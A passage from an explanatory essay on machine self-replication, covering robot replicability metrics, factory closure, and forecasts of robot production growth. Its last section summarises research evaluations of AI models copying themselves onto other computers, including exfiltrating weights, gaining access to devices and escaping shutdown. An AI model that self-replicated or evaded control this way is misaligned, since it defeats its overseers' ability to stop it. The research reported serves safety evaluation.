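If b is zero, the robots contribute nothing. Starting with one robot, there are 1 + 100t of them after t days, and starting with none, there are 100t. Added up over time, that makes t + 50t² robot-days against 50t², and the score up to day t is

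log((0.02 + t)/t).

This is the form Adams and Lipson hoped for, with c equal to 0.02 days. The score is 0.002 after ten days and 0.00002 after a thousand, and it tends to zero.

Now let b be 0.01, so that each robot's work yields one extra robot every 100 days. If N₀ is the number at the start, the equation has the solution

N = (N₀ + a/b)eᵇᵗ − a/b.

With one robot at the start, the bracket is 10,001. With none, it is 10,000. In the long run only the ratio of the two matters, so the score is log(1 + b/a), or log 1.0001, which is about 0.0001. Judged by its score, this robot is hardly different from the one that contributes nothing, but the number of robots develops very differently:

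| Day | Robots if b = 0, starting from none | Robots if b = 0.01, starting from none | Further robots if b = 0.01 and one is there at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,052 | 1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 17,183 | 3 |
| 365 | 36,500 | about 375,000 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | about 220 million | about 22,000 |

For the first few weeks, the number of robots would look almost normal. It reaches 10,000 around day 69, and from then on the robots' work adds more robots than the line would make without them. The calculation assumes that parts, power and floor space keep pace, which they could not do forever.

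The first robot is responsible for about 22,000 others by day 1,000, but its score is tiny because they are only one ten-thousandth of the total. If the line made only one robot a day by itself, the score would be about 0.01, and if it made one every hundred days, 0.69. In either case, the robots would be no better at building robots, and their number would still end up doubling every 69 days.

Adams and Lipson's model of a growing crystal behaves in the same way. The crystal grows exponentially once it has a seed, and a seed may also form spontaneously, with a fixed probability in each unit of time. When that probability is 0.999, a seed added at the start scores only 0.13, because one would almost certainly have formed soon anyway. The score rises to 2.35 at a probability of 0.1 and to about 6.9 at 0.001. They consider this intuitive, since adding a seed makes more difference when one is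 less likely to form by itself.

That is reasonable for a single seed or robot, but self-replicability measures the effect of adding one robot and misses the feedback from robots as a class. Nearly all of the 220 million robots exist because robots work on the line, and the others would keep working there if the first were removed.

Relative replicability, a more general quantity in the framework, compares any two states of the surroundings over any period. It can compare a factory where robots work on the line with an otherwise identical factory that excludes them. In the example, the logarithm of the ratio is about 6.1 over the first 1,000 days and rises without limit after that. Self-replicability can help a manager decide whether to add one robot, but deciding whether robots should build robots at all requires comparing the two factories.

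### Looking inside the machine

Adams and Lipson's scores require no knowledge of how a machine works. Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University took the opposite approach, which grew out of building robots. Freitas and Merkle quote the group's working definition of self-replication as "the process of assembling a functional robot from passive components", where the new robot is an exact copy of the one that assembles it.

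The group began with student projects in which eight teams designed LEGO robots that could assemble copies of themselves from a complete set of subsystems. According to Freitas and Merkle, the rules encouraged teams to use as many subsystems as possible and keep each one simple, so that nobody could win by joining two nearly finished halves. People steered the robots by remote control.

In *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system*, Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian (2003) described what was, to their knowledge, the first fully autonomous self-replicating robot. It consisted of four subsystems: a controller, a left tread, a right tread and a gripper with sensors. Freitas and Merkle report that it navigated a two-by-three-metre surface by using two light sensors to follow blue lines and detect silver spots. *Robotic self-replication* (Lee and Chirikjian, 2007) presents a later prototype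 that assembles six subsystems from partly structured surroundings.

The group's terminology distinguishes the remote-controlled robots from the autonomous ones. In a 2008 paper that Adams and Lipson quote, Lee, Moses and Chirikjian call a system "replicating" but not "self-replicating" if an outside agent controls the process, even partially. Adams and Lipson deliberately drop this condition and require only that "the current presence of a system positively influences the replication process."

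The two rules differ on Zykov's robots, which consist of identical swivelling cubes called Molecubes. A row of four can build another row of four by bending over, picking up cubes from a fixed feeding point and setting them down. Adams and Lipson's rule treats the robot the same whether the feeding point has a huge stock or a person keeps adding cubes. As they read the other group's rule, the person's involvement would mean the robot was merely replicating.

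Under the stricter rule, the Cruzr at the button is not self-replicating, because the factory's software controls the assembly. The same is true of the robot that earns money and orders its copy. The rule is less helpful in that case, because it doesn't count the months of work the robot did to get the copy made.

Within the machine, Lee and Chirikjian count the active elements in each subsystem and the connections between subsystems. *Concepts for 3D Printing-Based Self-Replicating Robot Command and Coordination Techniques* (2017) gives the formula for the degree of self-replication from the 2008 paper:

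D = (C_min / C_max) × (C_total / C_ave) × (1 / C_ave)

C_min and C_max are the complexities of the simplest and most complex modules, C_total is the total complexity of all modules, and C_ave is the average complexity per module. The first factor is largest when the modules are equally complex. The second is the number of modules, and the third is larger when the modules are simpler.

A hypothetical robot with a total complexity of 60, split into six modules of complexity 10, has a D of 1 × 6 × 1/10, or 0.6. Dividing it into thirty modules of complexity 2 raises D to 15. If it has six modules again, but a computer accounts for 35 of the complexity and the other five modules for 5 each, D falls below 0.09. The assembling robot has the most to do in the second case and the least in the third, where the most complex module arrives already built.

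Because of the third factor, D also depends on what counts as one element. Someone who counts ten elements wherever a colleague counts one will get a tenth of the colleague's score for the same robot. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, avoids this with a simpler ratio, which divides the complexity of the whole system by that of a part. If the parts differ widely, he recommends using the most complex one.

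Chirikjian roughly estimates the ratio at tens or hundreds for the physical replicators built so far, and perhaps millions for a bacterium, counting amino acids, lipids and nucleotide bases as its parts. He concludes that robots and bacteria differ in degree, not in kind. His figure for robots looks high for the LEGO machines. If the complexity of the whole is the sum of the complexities of its parts, the ratio can't exceed the number of parts, which was four for the 2003 robot and six for its successor. To reach the tens, one would have to count the work of assembly toward the whole's complexity, which Chirikjian allows, or use many more parts.

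Simpler parts would raise the ratio, but using a microprocessor keeps it low because a very elaborate factory has already built so much complexity into that one component. Suthakorn and Chirikjian accept that a truly self-replicating robot would ideally assemble all its own subsystems from the most fundamental components. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) takes a theoretical step towards this with a purely mechanical design, supported by computer simulations, whose building blocks are much simpler than those of earlier proposals.

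The complexity of the parts is not all that the surroundings can provide. Chirikjian also considers how much disorder the robot has to deal with, and measures it by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that a part lies in arrangement i. Suppose that a part can lie in any of four positions with equal probability. With logarithms to base 2, its entropy is two bits, and six such parts that lie independently of one another have twelve. If a tray holds every part in a known position, the entropy is zero, and the robot only has to pick the parts up. Symmetry helps as well: if the part looks and works the same after half a turn, only two of the four positions differ, and the entropy drops to one bit. A robot with a low degree of self-replication may therefore still have a hard job if its few parts lie in a heap.

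The two approaches can rate the same machine in opposite ways. The most complex part that the fuse robot handles is a robot complete except for its fuse, so Chirikjian's ratio is barely above its minimum of 1. Yet if nobody else inserts fuses, the robot's self-replicability is infinite, or undefined, because a second working robot would never appear without the first.

Adams and Lipson account for complexity indirectly. They compare a row of four Molecubes with a row of eight that copies itself at the same speed. The longer row scores higher because eight cubes are less likely than four to come together by chance, so part of its higher score reflects how improbable the first robot was. Chirikjian's ratio does not include speed or numbers. The fuse robots have almost the lowest ratio a replicator can have, but they would multiply for as long as both conveyor belts kept moving.

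## When machines build the production line too

None of the fuse robots can make a conveyor belt, a fuse or the rest of a robot. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which describes these imagined robots, mentions an old objection that an automated assembly line can make a car, but "no number of automobiles will ever be able to construct an assembly line."

That is true of cars, and so far of the Cruzr. But the industry that builds assembly lines includes steelworks, machine-tool makers, power stations and chip factories, and it also built its own machines. Whether machines can copy a production line therefore depends on what the whole industry can make, and we can learn little about that from a single product of the line.

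A line that makes robots but no further lines contributes only the constant a to the equation dN/dt = a + bN, however long it runs. Freitas and Merkle report that the Telefactors Working Group considered a 100-ton plant on the Moon that would make solar cells but no new plants. The group found that the plant would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of cells. If the plant and its copies first each built one new plant a year, there would be 8,192 plants after 13 years, and together they would make the million tons in under nine months.

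### Closure and the lunar factory

Closure is the degree to which a production system makes everything it needs to build another system like itself. The line in Liuzhou has very little closure. The best-known attempt to design a system with nearly complete closure came from the NASA study in the summer of 1980. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the resulting design, a factory that would expand and copy itself using lunar soil and sunlight.

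A spacecraft first lands a "seed" of 100 tons, roughly what four Apollo missions could have delivered. Paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the site and carry the soil to a chemical plant, which separates the minerals and extracts the useful elements with acid. One part of the factory casts these materials and cuts them into components with lasers, and another assembles the components into machines. A roof of solar cells provides the power. Unpacking takes the first year. After that, the factory makes 100 tons of its own components every year, enough for a second seed.

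The team estimated the power requirement at 1.7 megawatts, with a range of 0.47 to 11.5. A full description of the seed would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. Freitas and Zachary call such figures crude estimates. The team chose the one-year replication time as a trial value, then checked whether the masses and power needs looked consistent with it.

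Freitas and Zachary distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. A factory has matter closure if it can process materials in every way its own construction requires. It has energy closure if it can generate enough usable power for that construction. It has information closure if it can direct all the work itself. If people on Earth controlled the lunar robots remotely, the factory would lack information closure but could still have the other two. Even a completely closed factory would take in soil and sunlight, but it would collect and manage them without help.

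Designing for closure can go on for ever, because each missing part calls for a machine to make it, and that machine has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary give the condition under which the list of parts ends. Let r be the average number of further parts, not yet on the list, that the factory needs in order to make one part. Starting from n parts, the full list has

n(1 + r + r² + …) = n/(1 − r)

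parts if r is less than 1, and no end if r is 1 or more. A design with 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 if r is 0.5 and to 10,000 if r is 0.9. Industry on Earth, taken as a whole and with its human workers, shows that some finite list works, because all the machines that make machines are themselves products of industry. Nobody knew in 1981 how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be. Besides making every kind of part, the factory has to make enough of each, and fast enough.

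For raw materials, Freitas and Zachary calculated closure element by element. The extraction ratio of an element n is the number of kilograms of soil that the factory must process for each kilogram of product:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Oₙ is the element's share of the product, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction of the element that the chemical plant recovers. If an element makes up 2% of the product and 1% of the soil, and the plant recovers 93% of it, the ratio is about 2.2. The same batch of soil can yield all the elements in turn, so the element with the highest ratio determines how much soil the factory needs.

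The amount of soil needed depends heavily on the design. The lunar factory uses only 18 elements and reaches full materials closure at 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, or 4,500 tons for a new seed. A design with the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s needs 2,984 kilograms per kilogram of product, or nearly 300,000 tons per seed. Both designs pass 90% closure at between 2 and 14 kilograms, so most of the digging is for the last tenth. Freitas and Zachary therefore suggest that it may be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10% from Earth. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts", and they include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had expected them to make up 4 to 10% of the total.

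A factory with 95% closure may still depend on Earth, because these percentages are shares of mass and the calculation covers elements rather than finished parts. Lunar soil contains plenty of silicon, but a factory with tons of pure silicon may still be unable to make a computer chip. If every robot needs one chip from Earth, the factory can't build any robots without Earth, however little the chip weighs. *Are self replicating machines feasible* therefore treats near-100% closure of matter, energy and information as the most critical issue, and counts the tools that make the parts as well as the parts.

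### Factories that copy themselves without self-copying machines

A workshop might have a lathe that cuts shafts, a moulding machine that makes housings and a robot arm that assembles whatever it receives. None of these machines can copy itself, but if together they can make and assemble every part of all three, they can build a second workshop. Freitas and Merkle make the same point about a fully automated factory, which could replicate "even if none of the individual machines within that factory could directly replicate themselves."

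Parts of this already exist. Freitas and Merkle mention the Japanese firm Yamazaki Mazak, whose automated machining systems cut parts for the same kind of machine tools that make up those systems. Fanuc, also Japanese, opened a $38 million plant in January 1981 where robots made other robots, unattended for one or two of the three daily shifts. The plant was unprofitable and eventually shut. In a new version, which opened in 1998, a two-armed robot with a vision sensor and six force sensors assembles smaller robots.

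Both cases lack closure. Fanuc's robots assemble robots only if somebody supplies the parts. An automated line may run through the night without people, but Freitas and Merkle point out that engineers have to develop and debug nearly every robotic assembly process for its particular product. A factory in 2004 could not have planned and installed its own successor.

A system can achieve closure, meaning that it makes everything it needs, without replicating in the strict sense. Fabbaloo's *3d printing the key to the solar system* (2016) quotes a plan for a space industry that starts with simple machines and develops towards self-sufficiency. Each generation would build something significantly more advanced than itself. Even at full closure, the industry might never become a "self-replicator", because its products would not match it within any reasonable tolerance.

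In nanotechnology, the same distinction became an argument about safety. K. Eric Drexler had helped make the field famous, along with the fear of "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of control. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarises *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which he wrote with Chris Phoenix. Its central claim is that systems that do not replicate themselves can manufacture things from molecules more simply and efficiently.

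Phoenix and Drexler propose a factory with its machinery fixed in place. Its products can include another factory, but it doesn't need to be able to move about, live on natural resources or mutate. If an owner orders a second factory and supplies the materials, the two can then make two more, and capacity grows exponentially as long as someone keeps placing orders and supplying materials. Every copy of a self-contained replicator would also have to carry its own means of finding materials and energy, which adds weight and complexity without increasing output. A passage in Freitas and Merkle's book uses the term "exponential assembly" rather than "self-replication" because people are less likely to confuse it with living things. The same passage contrasts such a system with a chip factory, which cannot make another chip factory, so each generation of production lines costs more than the last.

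The fixed factory is still a replicator under Freitas and Merkle's broad definition. Phoenix and Drexler's point still holds, because it concerns what the factory can do when nobody supplies it. But fixing each factory in place does not slow exponential growth, so it offers little comfort to someone who worries about the amount of machinery rather than about machines on the loose.

### One imported part

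A simple model shows what happens when closure is almost complete. Suppose 1,000 robots build more robots, along with the production lines and power supply these need, so that their number grows by 1% a day and doubles about every 69 days. The system makes everything itself except one part, such as a joint bearing, and each new robot needs one. An outside supplier can deliver at most 1,000 bearings a day.

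For more than a year the limit makes no difference. The robots use 10 bearings on the first day and 20 a day after the first doubling. When there are 100,000 robots, growth of 1% a day requires all 1,000 bearings. That happens after

ln(100)/0.01 ≈ 460 days.

From then on the number rises by a constant 1,000 a day. An observer who saw only the first 15 months could not tell the system from a fully closed one by its growth.

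This assumes that nobody stores the unused bearings. If the supplier delivers 1,000 a day from the start and the robots keep the surplus, exponential growth lasts about six months longer, until about day 650, when there are nearly 650,000 robots. The stockpile then runs out, and production drops overnight from about 6,500 robots a day to 1,000.

Robots also wear out. If a fraction w of them fails each day, the number N follows

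dN/dt = min(0.01N, 1,000) − wN.

Suppose a robot lasts 1,000 days on average, so w is 0.001. Growth is a little slower at first, with a doubling time of 77 days, and the supply of bearings starts to limit it after about 512 days. The number of robots then rises slowly towards a ceiling of 1,000/0.001, or one million, at which all the bearings go into replacements.

| Day | Full closure, no wear | Imported bearings, no wear | Imported bearings and wear |
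|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,500 |
| 500 | 148,000 | 139,000 | 90,000 |
| 1,000 | 22 million | 640,000 | 448,000 |
| 2,000 | 485 billion | 1.6 million | 797,000 |

The figure of 485 billion robots is unrealistic because the system would run out of something else long before reaching it. The ceiling is realistic, and it equals the daily supply of the scarce part multiplied by the average life of a robot. Making robots last twice as long therefore raises the ceiling as much as doubling the supply does. Wear also matters under full closure, because if robots lasted less than 100 days on average, this system would lose them faster than it built them.

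The precision reducer plays a role in humanoid robots somewhat like that of the bearing. It is a gearbox that turns the fast, weak rotation of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked for the component that would run out first. They found that reducers are scarce, while cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year and about two million of another type. The typical humanoid in their analysis needs six planetary reducers and four of the other type, so the supply of either type limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry gets any.

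That is roughly 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, so the limit was still far off. The limit can also rise, because reducers need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres, and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold rise in output by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and think a sudden surge in demand could raise output by a factor of 10 to 30. The bearing in the model limits growth for ever because its supplier never expands. In practice, a shortage of one part often delays growth until somebody builds another factory for that part, and closure improves if robots build the factory.

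### How far robots build robots now

Companies tend to announce what a plant could make or what its robots will do. Production figures and descriptions of the robots' actual jobs are less common and more modest.

In 2025 Figure said that its humanoids would help build other humanoids within the year, on a line that could make up to 12,000 annually. According to its April 2026 production report, the company had delivered over 350 of its third-generation robots and cut the interval between robots from a day to an hour. More than 80% passed the final tests on the first attempt. Parts came from hundreds of suppliers. The report lists research, data collection, housework and the development of commercial uses as the finished robots' jobs, but not building robots. Some may still work on the line, but Figure has not published a result for its 2025 promise.

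According to AlgeriaTech, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced the thousandth robot of this model on 23 July 2026. That makes about 650 in three months, or seven a day, whereas building one an hour around the clock would have produced about 2,000. The company's earlier claims also call for some caution. In February 2025 Adcock said that a "fleet" of Figure's robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the carmaker's South Carolina factory had a single Figure robot doing one limited task. Until March, the robot had only practised that task outside production hours.

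UBTECH's figure of 10,000 robots a year for Liuzhou is also a capacity, not an output. The company sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*, and Gasgoo puts sales for the first half of 2026 at 921. Both sales figures predate the plant, so they show demand rather than what the new line can do. Kanchwala's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* reports that testing alone takes over four hours per robot, so ten minutes is the interval at which robots leave the line, not the time it takes to make one.

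According to MERICS's *UBTech*, the company acknowledged in January 2026 that its latest model, the Walker S2, was at most half as efficient as a human worker. Such a robot can still be worth having if it is cheap and works at night, but its low efficiency explains why humanoids in Liuzhou move pallets while other machines and people do the assembly.

Tesla's numbers are larger but refer to the future. Sacra's *Figure vs Apptronik vs Agility Robotics* gives the company's 2026 target as 50,000 to 100,000 Optimus humanoids, three to six times Denain and Rivière's estimate of what all manufacturers together made in 2025. Leju, another Chinese maker, has an automated line in Foshan with a capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

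The fastest reported growth is at the Chinese company PrimeBOT. Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) reports that the daily capacity of the company's line rose from 10 to 240 robots in 37 days, and that the company finished its 10,000th humanoid two weeks after its 5,000th. Finishing 5,000 robots in two weeks means making more than 350 a day, so capacity must have kept rising or other lines must also have been producing them. During the 37 days, the line's capacity doubled about every eight days, far faster than any serious estimate for machines that copy their own factories. A company can grow this fast for a few weeks by hiring workers, installing equipment and buying parts that other firms already make, so rapid growth in the number of robots is not evidence that robots are causing it.

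The clearest recent test of humanoids on a real production line took place in the car industry. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a new model for controlling robots, and the results of a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that at plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into containers. One AI model kept track of the task while another controlled the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of additional training had markedly improved performance, which fell only slightly on the real lines.

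The companies describe the trial as a proof of concept and have not published the number of attempts, the time per task or the speed of the line. Without these figures, nobody can work out what the robots would save. Even with a 96% success rate at each step, a robot doing a long job of 20 steps would finish without an error only 44% of the time if nobody corrected its mistakes. Production lines do correct mistakes, and Figure's has more than 50 inspection points, but correction takes time and often people.

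Picking brackets is also easier than assembling a robot, which involves inserting, screwing and wiring. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports results for the previous model, from July 2026. An Apollo humanoid with five-fingered hands screwed in a light bulb in 36% of attempts and unscrewed one in 92%. A pair of robot arms with simple grippers achieved 89.6% on precise insertion. If these results are typical, arms of the kind already installed in Liuzhou will take over assembly before humanoids do.

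Robots thus do some of the work of making robots, mostly handling parts and some assembly. None of these manufacturers reports using robots to make the reducers and chips, or to plan and install the next production line.

### How fast a robot economy could double

The NASA design gives the most dramatic forecast. Freitas and Zachary calculated that a lunar factory left to grow could produce about a million tons a year after ten years and more than four billion after 18, roughly the industrial output of the whole world at the time. The forecast depends on an assumption that is easy to overlook. If each factory builds one copy a year by itself, after the first year of setting up, the number N after T years follows from

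T = 1 + log₂N.

That gives 512 factories after ten years, with an output of 51,200 tons a year, and 13 million tons after 18. For the higher figures, Freitas and Zachary assume that all existing factories work together on the next one, which starts to help as soon as it is ready:

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

In the optimum case, the factories share each job perfectly, and their number multiplies by about 2.7 each year instead of 2. After 18 years, this gives about 300 times as many factories. Nearly all of the four billion tons therefore depends on thousands and eventually millions of factories sharing work perfectly.

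In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on existing industry to estimate how fast an automated economy on Earth could grow. The data come from the American government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and from figures on the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, that it can therefore also operate robots, and that production methods stay as they were in 2017. He then calculates the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand if it reinvested everything, using a method from von Neumann, who also worked on self-replicating machines.

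Binder finds that physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction time is included. A one-industry example shows how such a number arises. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $70 of new machines a year, after replacing what wears out and paying for materials and energy. If all of it is reinvested, capacity grows at 70% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in almost exactly a year. If people consume half of the $70, growth is 35% and doubling takes two years. With the full tables, Binder gets 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output.

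Today's economy grows much more slowly than a fully automated one could because there is little point in building factories that nobody can staff. Americans consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. If robots can do the work, industry can also build the robots to staff new factories.

The doubling takes a year because robots need factories to work in, and those factories need steel, electricity and buildings. The robots themselves add little to that time. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker at $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. In his tables, robots and their chips make up so small a share of output that a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the growth rate. Even if a robot could assemble another robot in an hour, the whole economy would grow little faster if power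 stations still took years to build.

Growth would be slower at first, because hardly any of the necessary robots and automated factories exist yet. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

Denain and Rivière ask how fast people could expand robot production if robots suddenly became very useful, and largely leave out robots that build robots. The initial pace depends on how quickly factories can be built, which takes six to nine months in China if money is no object and two years or more in most Western countries. They also draw on past emergencies such as the Second World War, which raised the growth of American tank production from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold a year. A similar acceleration today would double the yearly output of drones and robot arms every 10 to 16 months. If demand surges at the end of 2027, they think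 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

| Source | What doubles | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Zachary | Mass of a lunar factory | 1 year | A trial value that the designers chose |
| Binder | Output of a fully automated economy | About 1 year, or under 2 with construction delays | AI can do all human work, and all output goes into growth |
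| Binder | The same economy with half its output consumed | 20 months | As above |
| Denain and Rivière | Humanoids made per year, 2022 to 2025 | 6 months | None, but from a tiny base |
| Denain and Rivière | Drones, arms and wheeled robots made per year after a surge in demand | 10 to 16 months | People run the expansion, as in past emergencies |

The similarity of these numbers is only limited reassurance. NASA assumed its figure of one year, whereas Binder's analysis produced one. Denain and Rivière's figures are for the output of one kind of product, which can grow quickly by drawing labour and materials from the rest of the economy, and an economy as a whole cannot grow this way.

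Binder considers several objections. Some tasks may resist automation, but he argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because everyone else can move to the remaining tasks. He is right about the number of workers but optimistic about their skills. If the remaining task is maintaining the machines in a chip factory, a former lorry driver may need years of training, which is long compared with a doubling time of one year. Minerals are a weaker constraint because mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive ores would barely slow growth. Oil would run short, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

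The tables also group products into 402 industries, so a single scarce component, such as a precision reducer, disappears into an average. Binder's discussion does not resolve this limitation, and the model of the imported bearing shows how much one such part can matter. Binder could reply that the reducer factories expand with everything else in a fully automated economy, which is correct if closure is complete. His estimate therefore applies to an economy that has already closed all the gaps. It is much less useful for judging how long closing them would take, and the 2017 tables do not show which parts will be hard for robots to make.

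Governments could also forbid or slow the expansion. Binder expects regulation to cause delays but doubts that it can prevent growth everywhere, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. The input-output tables provide no evidence for or against this political prediction. A robot economy needs land, power lines, ports and mines, which are large, visible and slow to build, so a government that wants to stop it has years to notice them.

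## AI models copying themselves onto existing computers

Software that copies itself does not need new factories or power lines, because it can run on computers already in homes, offices and data centres. Each computer has an operating system, the program that manages the machine, and every operating system has a command for copying files, which the software can use to copy itself.

This line copies any file, whether it is a holiday photograph or an AI model, and the file contributes nothing to the process. If someone copies a model's file to a second disk, the model has not replicated itself, and the new file does nothing until a computer runs it. To find out how a program contributes to its own copying, we have to look at it while it is running.

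### Where Tierra keeps the constructor

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray developed around 1990, is a simulated world of short programs that share a computer's memory and processor time. The programs copy themselves into free memory with occasional errors, so they evolve.

A program in Tierra seems to read itself and write out what it finds, and some researchers have classed it as a machine that copies itself by self-inspection, without a separate description. Taylor instead takes the instructions in memory to be the description, like von Neumann's tape, because they do nothing until the system passes them to a processor. He takes the program's behaviour when the processor carries them out to be the equivalent of von Neumann's machine.

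On this analysis, a program in Tierra contains only two of von Neumann's four components, B, the instructions that do the copying, and D, whatever else the program does. The constructor, A, is the simulated processor that interprets the instructions, and most of it belongs to Tierra's operating system. The controller, C, determines when each instruction runs and also belongs to the operating system. Von Neumann's tape is φ(A + B + C + D), while a program in Tierra is φ(B + D).

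Errors can therefore change B and D, and later copies inherit the changes. No program contains a description of A, so errors cannot change it, and the rules for interpreting instructions never evolve.

If a machine carries B, an error in the copying instructions can end its line of descent. Taylor considers surroundings that do the copying instead. Errors could not disrupt the copying then, but every string of instructions would copy equally well, so natural selection could not favour any of them. Computers copy ordinary files in this way. If some AI models spread more than others, it is because of what they do when they run, or because people prefer them.

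### The components of an AI model

An AI model's weights are a file of numbers that, like von Neumann's tape, does nothing by itself but can be both interpreted and copied. An inference program and the hardware it runs on do the job of his constructor, A, by reading the weights and doing the arithmetic that turns a question into an answer. The copy command does the job of his copier, B.

The running model can do C's job. A language model only produces text, but developers can connect it to an agent program, often called scaffolding, which carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. The model can then start the copying, install an inference program on a second computer and start a second agent there. In Taylor's notation, the weights come close to φ(C + D).

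The boundary between what is copied and the system that runs it is less fixed here than in Tierra, whose programs cannot reach the processor that interprets them. If the usual inference program does not work on a new computer, an AI agent can install a different one or write its own. The agent may therefore have to set up the software before its copy can run, whereas the Cruzr robot at the control panel only starts a production line that is ready to run.

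A model that copies itself still depends on others to provide hardware and electricity and to pay for them. The size of its file affects how long copying takes, but not how much skill it requires. A model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training) takes up a terabyte at two bytes each. Uploading it would take more than nine days over a slow home connection of ten megabits a second, but little more than two hours at a gigabit a second. A model with 14 billion parameters would take about six hours at the slower speed and four minutes at the faster one.

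### Early tests, and what they counted as a copy

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first successes in December 2024. Their larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025), tested 32 models with the same scaffolding. It defined self-replication as an AI system creating "a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functions, on a device it can access.

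The task had four stages: getting access to the target, transferring the files, installing and starting the model, and starting the agent program. The researchers asked each system to replicate itself but gave it no procedure. The tests took place in isolated software environments on a physical server, with basic tools already installed. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded in at least one of their ten attempts. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

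An attempt counted as successful if the new model and agent program were running and answered queries. The copy did not have to make another copy, although Pan and colleagues argue that it could. The newest models in the study date from January 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The study's most useful contribution is its condition on what counts as self-replication. Pan and colleagues mainly chose models whose weights anyone can download, and left out those available only through a company's remote service. A copied agent that used such a service would still depend on the company's servers, so the company could stop both the original and the copy by switching off the servers.

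Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute took a different approach in April 2025 with RepliBench, a suite of 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's control, replicating onto a computer, and staying there for a long time. The five leading models of the time succeeded on many of the tasks but did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. The institute explains that a model probably cannot replicate autonomously unless it can do all the component tasks, and even then it might fail to combine them.

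In 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported success rates of 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both models set up copies of Qwen, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of copying themselves. In von Neumann's formula, each is a machine that builds some other X, as a Cruzr would be if it built a forklift. The Qwen copy can work without Claude or GPT, but it may be less able than its builder to repeat the process.

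### Television boxes and a simulated network

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked how much of the self-replication process small models could carry out on cheap devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them.

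华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, lists the steps as finding a device, gaining the ability to run programs on it, setting up inference and spreading further. Conventional automation gets stuck at setting up inference, because each combination of chip, driver and operating system can fail in its own way. An AI model can read the error message and try something else, whereas a conventional worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, follows fixed instructions.

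In one experiment, a Qwen model with nine billion parameters had to install a different model, a Llama with eight billion, on nine types of hardware, and succeeded on eight. A further experiment let small models leave notes for later copies of themselves. Their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The weights stay the same, but the notes can vary and pass from one generation to the next, so this is reproduction in a limited sense.

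In another test, the researchers split Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android television boxes bought for about $55 each. Each box had four gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word). Because the researchers did the splitting themselves, the test demonstrates that cheap boxes can run such a model, but not that the model could arrange this by itself.

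At that speed, 1,000 tokens take 43 minutes. If a model has to read and write 100,000 tokens to set up one copy, and reads as slowly as it writes, the job would take about three days. This fits with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that replicators of this kind would take days to double in number.

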